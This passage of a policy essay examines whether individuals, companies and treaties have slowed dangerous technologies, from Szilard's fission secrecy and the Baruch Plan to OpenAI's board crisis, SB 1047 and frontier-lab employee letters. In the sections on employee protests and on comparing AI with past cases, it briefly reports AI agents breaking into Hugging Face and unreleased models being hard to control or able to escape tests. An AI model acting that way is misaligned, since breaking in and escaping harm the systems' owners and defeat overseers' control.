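J was 1.31. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, this means a leader one standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is a very large effect. When Jones and Olken shifted the comparison to five or six years before the deaths, they found nothing unusual, as one would expect if the deaths caused the changes.

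The effect on growth was stronger in autocracies, at about 2.1 percentage points, and strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. There was no detectable effect in democracies.

The term (1 − ρ) accounts for how replaceable leaders are. If every successor were identical to the leader who died, ρ and J would both be 1, however powerful the leaders were. So the result for democracies has at least two possible explanations. Courts and legislatures may restrain leaders, or parties may choose successors who resemble the people they replace.

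It is also much easier to show that leaders matter in general than to identify which ones mattered. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions and found that few were statistically significant.

A leader who can't noticeably change economic growth, which depends on the decisions of millions of people, may still be able to change the release date of a model. Frontier AI companies whose founders control the votes look more like weakly constrained autocracies than democracies, though this is only an analogy. A head of government with wide powers over exports may also have more influence on AI than on growth.

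### Szilard and the graphite measurements

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had almost no formal power. When scientists discovered nuclear fission, he had neither a job nor a home, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. But he had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions for over five years, longer than anyone else, and feared that Nazi Germany would use one to build a bomb.

In the spring of 1939, Leo Szilard and a few friends asked physicists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing on fission. Most were willing, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, which ended the plan. In April the team published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons, enough to suggest that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

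Szilard had more success the next year. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is a convenient choice if it is pure enough. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep the result secret.

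In Germany, Walther Bothe measured a much higher value in January 1941. The German project gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Historians now dispute this part of the story. Park, Herzele and Koeth argue in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) that Germany rejected graphite for practical reasons. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted in 1939 that carbon's absorption would be 3.0 millibarns (a unit for how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons), the value Fermi later measured. Bothe measured 7.5, largely because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

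Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron only about three months after Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but thought that making purer graphite was practically impossible. The United States could make graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had nothing comparable, and its steel industry was already desperately short of coke.

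If this is right, knowing Fermi's number would have led the Germans to suspect their graphite less than a year earlier than they did, and it wouldn't have given them the materials to make better graphite. Szilard's secrecy about graphite probably changed the war much less than the traditional story suggests.

His broader campaign had a more definite result. In April 1940 an American admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that, unknown to Turner, described the easiest route to a bomb. Long conversations with Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner also influenced the physicist Gregory Breit, who in June got journal editors to send him uranium papers before printing them. Within weeks physicists had stopped publishing sensitive fission research in the United States, a year and a half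 before the country entered the war.

The government would surely have imposed secrecy once it had a bomb project, so Szilard and his friends probably brought the secrecy forward by only a year or two. The secrecy also had a drawback, because in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

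### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four directors on OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Unusually, OpenAI's business was controlled by a non-profit board that could put its mission ahead of profit, so on paper these four people had more power over their chief executive than the directors of almost any other frontier AI company.

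The directors who removed Sam Altman easily found someone to do his job, naming two interim chief executives in three days, but they could not replace everyone else. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered work to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that depended on the company staying together. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the removal, signed the letter too.

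OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back within five days. Three of the directors who had removed him left the board. One of them, Sutskever, left the company in May 2024.

The board's decision removed Altman for less than a week, and there is no good evidence that it delayed any model. The change to the board lasted much longer, and future directors learned how hard it would be to dismiss a chief executive whose staff would leave with him. Even if the board had held firm, Altman and most of the staff could have continued at Microsoft. That would have changed who built OpenAI's next models and probably delayed them by some months, but the researchers and their knowledge would still have been available.

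### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

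California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The legislature could have overridden the veto, but it hadn't overridden one in more than forty years.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed the transparency law now in force. The veto therefore delayed the legal requirement to have a safety plan by about a year. The stricter parts of SB 1047 have not returned. California law still does not require developers to hold back an unreasonably dangerous model, and leading developers are only now preparing to hire outside auditors under the voluntary White House Accord.

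This is the clearest case here of one person's choice making a difference, because the bill needed only his signature. It would have covered every leading American developer, since all of them do business in California. The bill might not have survived legal challenges or changed developers' behavior very much. A different Democratic governor might also have vetoed it, because many technology companies and some prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it. But the legislature had passed it by a wide margin, so it's quite plausible that another governor would have signed it.

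### Employees who object

OpenAI's staff used their collective power to bring back their chief executive, and workers at other companies have used theirs against management. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let its contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise that lasted until February 2025. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, so the protest affected who did the work much more than whether it happened.

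Employees have since tried to deal with this problem by organising across companies. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. Hundreds of staff at those two companies signed a letter urging limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They argued that officials were exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this tactic could work only while nobody knew what the others would do.

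Someone who resigns alone can also succeed if he reveals something. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements that May, OpenAI stopped using them and released former employees from the ones they had signed. His departure probably didn't slow the company's research, but it left hundreds of people freer to talk about it.

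The largest joint effort so far is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), 1,224 a day later (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

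They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

The letter had so much support from the top that we can't treat it as something employees forced on their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. This support made the letter easier for employees to sign and harder for politicians to dismiss.

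So far the letter has mainly changed how people in the industry talk. In September, Amodei (2026) used the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress. But he gave two other reasons for changing his mind, that AI was speeding up its own development and that the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed him, so he might well have written the essay without the letter. Washington has since opened a dialogue with Beijing, but it hasn't announced any programme to build the tools the signatories asked for.

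By November some employees had gone further. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said that these models were very hard to control in internal tests and that many employees no longer thought anyone could safely release them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models entirely, and several said that executives were out of touch with the danger.

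The two dozen sources were anonymous, and they are too few to show how many of their thousands of colleagues agree. But outsiders have almost no other way to learn about models that companies haven't released, so even an imprecise warning is useful.

One proposal was for companies to keep their most powerful models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The recent break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since one of the two models that carried it out was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. Keeping a model internal limits who can misuse it, but does little to stop it from escaping a test or helping to build its successor.

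OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had already delayed the training of a recent model. Neither promised to stop training. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, objected that chief executives with enormous financial conflicts of interest still make the release decisions. Two weeks after Mills's article, its main known effect was to make the public more aware of the disagreement.

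### Amodei's Race to the Top

Someone who fears that AI companies are dangerous can resign, protest or start a better one. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. He explains the strategy behind it, which he calls the Race to the Top, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei argues that the risk of AI depends heavily on how people build and govern the technology, so a careful company can lower the risk for everyone. It can publish safety methods that other companies adopt. Its good practices can attract the best researchers, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. It can also publish detailed analyses of the risks, which help society supervise AI better. He stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

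His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

If this works, it answers the replaceability objection. Another company might have built models as capable as Claude at about the same time, but a company that cared only about sales wouldn't have pulled its rivals towards better safeguards. But the evidence for the recruitment effect is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

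In a more recent example, which outsiders can check, Amodei committed Anthropic in September to embedded evaluators, outside experts who check a company's safety practices with the same sort of access as employees. OpenAI quickly made the same commitment, as the Race to the Top predicts, though both companies were also under pressure after a summer of security incidents. By November both had let evaluators in, but according to Mowshowitz neither was giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. It's unclear how much of the practice either company will keep.

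Amodei himself admits the most serious difficulty, which is that a company in the lead can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both.

Anthropic can't directly make a capability arrive sooner by more than its lead over the next company, but its indirect effect could be much larger. A successful competitor gives OpenAI and Google a reason to spend more and release sooner, and it shows investors there is room for another frontier company. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to separate from the excitement ChatGPT had already caused.

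Amodei also concedes that a company without the best model can still lead on safety, though with less influence. So the case for staying in first place depends on how much influence over safety it adds, compared with how much it hurries everyone else. The promise to embed evaluators doesn't settle this, because a company with the second-best model could have made it too, and rivals might still have felt pressure to match it.

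Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that even the best current safety practices are far from good enough for superintelligence. If he's right, making every company as careful as Anthropic would do little to make up for reaching superintelligence sooner. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei hasn't explained how he would find out that he was wrong.

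## Have powerful technologies been held back before?

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe people couldn't build AI safely. A determinist would expect someone else to carry on. Scientists and governments have tried to hold back dangerous technologies several times since 1945, and in at least one case they started before anyone had built the technology. Some of these efforts failed completely, but others have lasted for decades.

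### The offer to give up the bomb

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put them under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the offer to a new UN commission on atomic energy. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the history of the offer, known as the Baruch Plan, for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies.

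The plan began as a report by consultants to the State Department, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors could never catch every cheat if countries kept their own bomb-making facilities, so they wanted a UN authority to own all the uranium mines and do all the dangerous work. Its plants would be spread around the world so that no country would hold most of them if the system collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for bombs. Other scientists soon doubted that denaturing would work, and later experience proved them right.

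Baruch made the plan tougher. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The Soviet Union would also have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only in later stages. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the United States wanted to see both before committing itself.

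The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months, though only the United States had any at the time, and would then punish its own violators. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

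Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have failed for any of several reasons. Whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would be exposed if the other then backed out. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Joseph Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep their bombs to offset the larger Soviet army, and they expected to stay ahead for years. American officials often knew little about their own country's position, and one war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

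Better diplomacy probably wouldn't have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or two powers of roughly equal strength. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

The United States fell back on secrecy, although Soviet spies had already stolen some of its bomb secrets during the war. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up quickly. But he had approved a public primer on the bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concludes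 from such leaks that even an AI project as secretive as the wartime one would have rivals close behind it. He argues that nobody should therefore put off safety research until the last moment.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons, and President John F. Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

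The main legal barrier is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members agree never to build any and to accept inspections, and they get help with civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has left. (North Korea did start its weapons work while it was a member.)

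We can't tell from Kennedy's number how much of this was due to the treaty. He was warning the public and may have been too pessimistic about what countries would have done without it. Many governments that joined the NPT had no interest in a bomb and gave up nothing by signing.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in 2016, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance that a country would be pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

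The difference is larger than it may look. Suppose we treat these figures as a constant yearly chance *p* of starting a programme. The chance that a country starts one within *n* years is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over twenty years, that comes to about a 75% chance of pursuing a bomb for a country outside the treaty and 20% for a similar country inside it. Pursuing a bomb isn't the same as getting one, so these figures aren't forecasts of how many nuclear states there would have been.

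The evidence still isn't conclusive. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Governments that want a bomb have strong reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have had different intentions. But such a hidden difference would have to be very large to reverse Fuhrmann and Lupu's own result, which remains the best estimate available.

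American protection and pressure also helped the treaty limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States' promise to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan gave them less reason to build their own bombs. It also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on its protection, to abandon secret weapons programmes. In these cases a stronger state used its power to stop others from adopting a weapon, which is the reverse of the mechanism determinists describe.

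For a long time, neither superpower accepted comparable limits on itself. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Later treaties brought the numbers down, but New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. President Trump had declined a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. He wanted a wider agreement that would include China.

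### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. He gave up fairly little, because germs are hard to aim and slow to act, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, and it came into force in 1975.

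The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a secret programme in which tens of thousands of people worked on agents including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Many of them worked for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British officials, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

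The largest known violation lasted most of two decades, and it took an insider to expose it. Diplomats spent much of the 1990s drafting a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and laboratories. This conflict between openness and security was much the same as the one Zaidi and Dafoe describe from 1946.

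*Our WMD treaties are working* nonetheless counts the convention among several agreements that have curbed, to varying degrees, the spread and use of the worst weapons. This view has some merit, since no government today admits to having biological weapons, while several boast of their nuclear ones. But the Soviet case shows that a country can publicly accept a norm while secretly ignoring it completely.

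### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off.

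In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The scientists had no authority to enforce the pause, but nobody is known to have broken it.

Scientists' voluntary pause on some genetic engineering experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, while keeping a few experiments off limits. The more worrying experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they couldn't survive outside. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded. It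 began to relax them within three years, as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

The scientists who asked for the pause were the leaders of the field. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants and on journals that their colleagues edited. A researcher who ignored the pause would have struggled to claim credit for her work without revealing that she had done it. Most importantly, the pause was short, and biologists could then resume almost all the work they had given up.

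Biologists' voluntary limits on genetic engineering didn't bind people who didn't want to publish. While biologists were meeting at Asilomar, the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, partly to use the new genetics in weapons.

### Chemicals that destroyed ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, didn't burn and weren't poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned them in most spray cans within several years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

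Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members met regularly to review the science, and by 1992 they had agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. Poorer countries got more time, and from 1990 they had a fund to help them pay for the change.

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that haven't joined. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing its supplies and customers, when it could otherwise have captured the business that members gave up. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol lists.

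A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when they seemed likely. The prospect of a ban made substitutes worth developing, as public subsidies did for solar and wind power, so negotiators didn't have to wait until a good substitute existed for every use.

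Some producers broke the ban, but scientists could detect this by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed molecules and its DNA from right-handed ones. In principle, scientists could build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms, but nobody is known to have done so.

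In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. If it found enough food whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. The group thought such a cell was at least ten years away. Kate Adamala, one of its members, had been working towards mirror cells and gave the work up.

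They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for such work, unless there was strong evidence that it would be safe. They didn't object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Much of the argument has been about which research to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in a cell, would make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. At the end of 2025 the restraint still depended mainly on voluntary promises by scientists and funders. It has lasted only a short time, during which no one could have built a mirror cell anyway.

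### What the successes share

Two collections of cases put these efforts in context. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held off because of harms that would mostly fall on others. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers a broader set of technologies that people delayed or abandoned for any reason, including cost and bureaucratic infighting. Maas's longer list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper study.

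Four conditions seem to matter most in the cases above: how much people give up by abstaining, whether others can see them cheat, how many producers there are, and whether something else can do the same job.

| Case | Cost of abstaining | Visible cheating | Few producers | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very high for both powers | Only with intrusive inspections | Yes | None | Never began |
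| Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1970 | High for countries with dangerous enemies, low for many others | Mostly | Yes | Protection by a nuclear ally | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Low for the United States, apparently higher for the Soviet Union | No | No | Other weapons | Large secret violation |
| Pause on gene splicing, 1974–75 | Low | Among scientists who publish | Yes | Weakened bacteria | Held for seven months, then became rules |
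| Montreal Protocol, since 1989 | Moderate, then falling | Yes | Yes | Some at first, more later | About 99% phased out |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Low so far | Partly | Yes | Mirror molecules without cells | Holding, but barely tested |

Six cases are far too few to measure the importance of each condition, and some of the entries are judgement calls. But the pattern makes sense if we think about the choice facing a possible cheat. Let B be what it would gain by cheating, q the chance that others catch it, and S what it would lose if they did. Cheating pays when

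B > qS

Limits on gene splicing held because there was little to gain by breaking them. The Montreal Protocol reduced the gain from cheating by encouraging substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and it increased the penalty through trade restrictions. Air measurements and trade records also made cheating fairly likely to be detected. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the chance of detection was close to zero, so the treaty could restrain only governments that saw almost no gain in cheating or that kept their word for other reasons.

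AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* names social norms as one of the main explanations for restraint, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that deliberately infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would risk far more than a fine, because doctors might refuse to work with it again. Regulators also tend to err on the side of refusal, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely notice when they reject something good.

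Acting early also helps. Berg and his colleagues acted when their field was tiny, and the mirror-life scientists acted before theirs had a product. A few respected people can set the norms for a small field, though they can also undo them. Climate scientists long avoided research on deliberately cooling the planet. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke that taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

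### Whether anyone gave up much

A sceptic can accept all this and say that people abstain only from things they don't much want. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro open their study of why states seek the bomb with a good example. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said that building one there "would be stupid. We have no threats", as Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote him. If most of the countries that might have built bombs felt as safe as he did, the NPT's long membership list is less impressive. (Brazil's armed forces were secretly working on enriching uranium in those same years, so the admiral's view wasn't the only one.)

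Many entries on Maas's list are also weak examples of restraint, because the technologies had limited use or practical drawbacks. Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built, but it's hard to think of a military use for it. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive. Maas says that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the electric cars' heavy batteries and short range seem a better explanation.

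Barnett and colleagues had already argued more generally that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. If that is right, we can learn very little about AI from lists of successful restraint.

Maas's main reply, in his Verfassungsblog essay, is that hindsight misleads us in the other direction. People remember the weapons that governments failed to stop better than the ones they never built, and easily assume that anything abandoned would never have worked. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. Only ten countries have built their own bombs (today's nine and South Africa, which dismantled its six around 1990), so at least two-thirds of those efforts ended without a bomb. Some of the countries that never built one had dangerous neighbours and had spent years on the work.

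Ukraine is a harder example. It inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up and handed them over to Russia by 1996, in return for promises to respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine couldn't simply have used the weapons. But many Ukrainians now wish their leaders had kept them, and other governments have surely noticed.

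AI Impacts looked for cases where the loss was large and found three outside the military. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates:

- Cooling the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
- Some countries have banned nuclear power or made it extremely expensive, at a cost of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Much of the harm comes from the pollution of the fuels they burn instead.
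- Pharmaceutical companies could have tested COVID-19 vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers. Not doing so may have cost over $1 trillion and at least 100,000 lives. Researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods.

These numbers are very uncertain. Nobody knows whether cooling the planet would work as hoped, and AI Impacts' own summary of the vaccine case gives the benefit only as "billions or trillions". But even if the estimates are ten times too high, people gave up a great deal.

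But the person who decided to hold back often lost little. The benefits of cleaner air go to everyone who breathes it rather than to the company that builds the reactor. A vaccine maker that finished two months earlier might not have sold many more doses. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. It's also a serious problem for applying them to AI, because AI companies can charge directly for what they make.

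The examples are also awkward for supporters of restraint because norms strong enough to stop a valuable technology can stop one that would do good. The AI Impacts author thinks that current rules on nuclear power are a grave mistake, and volunteers could have saved many lives during the pandemic. Opponents of nuclear power could point to Chernobyl and later Fukushima, and much of the public came to oppose building any reactors instead of calling for better ones.

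### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has few producers, and they depend on even fewer chip suppliers. In this respect it is much like CFCs or nuclear weapons, but it is harder to define. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials that are unevenly distributed. Chips fit that description fairly well, but training methods and model weights don't, since people can copy them at almost no cost.

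*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore treats the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also has inspectors, as the strongest precedents for AI. Members of the chemical treaty had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, but international investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after it joined. AI would also be harder to inspect. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear reactor is recognisable early in its construction, while a data centre that trains an AI may be hard to tell apart from one that updates a search engine.

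The largest difference is how much people would lose by abstaining. There was no gene-splicing industry in 1974. Frontier AI already earns its developers billions of dollars, and thousands of researchers have built their careers on it. Maas suggests that some past technologies were easier to abandon because they required long programmes with uncertain rewards and produced nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell almost every improvement as soon as they make it.

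Countries may also keep benefiting from more AI for longer than they did from more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that a country gains little from extra nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and retaliate, so two rivals can both decide that they have enough. They see no obvious point at which rivals would have enough AI. The public in 1946 also knew that atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and efforts to put the bomb under international control still failed. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 alarmed specialists but did far less damage than the bombing of Hiroshima.

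Efforts to control AI have some advantages over the effort to control nuclear weapons in 1946. The leading powers are less divided than Truman and Stalin were, and they know much more about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe also mention that a shared danger can make governments consider ideas that would normally sound naive. For a few months in 1946, for example, the United States, then the only nuclear power, had an official policy of giving up its nuclear weapons under a proposed plan.

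The historical record supports some kinds of restraint more than others. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons resembles the cases where restraint required little sacrifice, because almost no legitimate customer would lose anything. Developers could also agree to leave out a few dangerous abilities while selling everything else, much as biologists set aside certain experiments. Such a deal needs a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. Oppenheimer's group hoped denatured nuclear fuel would provide one, but was disappointed. Developers who publish a model's weights face a similar problem, since others can retrain the model to ignore its safeguards.

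A halt to all frontier training would be much closer to the Baruch Plan. The two leading powers would have to give up something both consider vital, under inspections neither has accepted.

Supporters of a halt may also need a better result than any of these efforts achieved. AI Impacts points out that most risks grow with the amount of a technology in use, so two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one. Nine nuclear states are far better than 25, and a few illegal CFC factories didn't stop the ozone layer from recovering. But if MIRI is right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty that stopped all but one project would still have failed.

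## Why some technologies were hard to govern once in use

The scientists who limited gene splicing and warned about mirror bacteria acted early. Governments more often face a technology that millions of people already use and industries depend on. They phased out CFCs, but in other cases they acted decades late or could no longer get rid of the technology.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change it fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but rarely engage with the rest of his work.

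Collingridge's example was the car (Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 engineers and governments could still have changed its design and use without much trouble, but they couldn't have predicted smog or lead in petrol. Seventy years later everyone could see the problems, but so much else depended on cars that they were hard to change.

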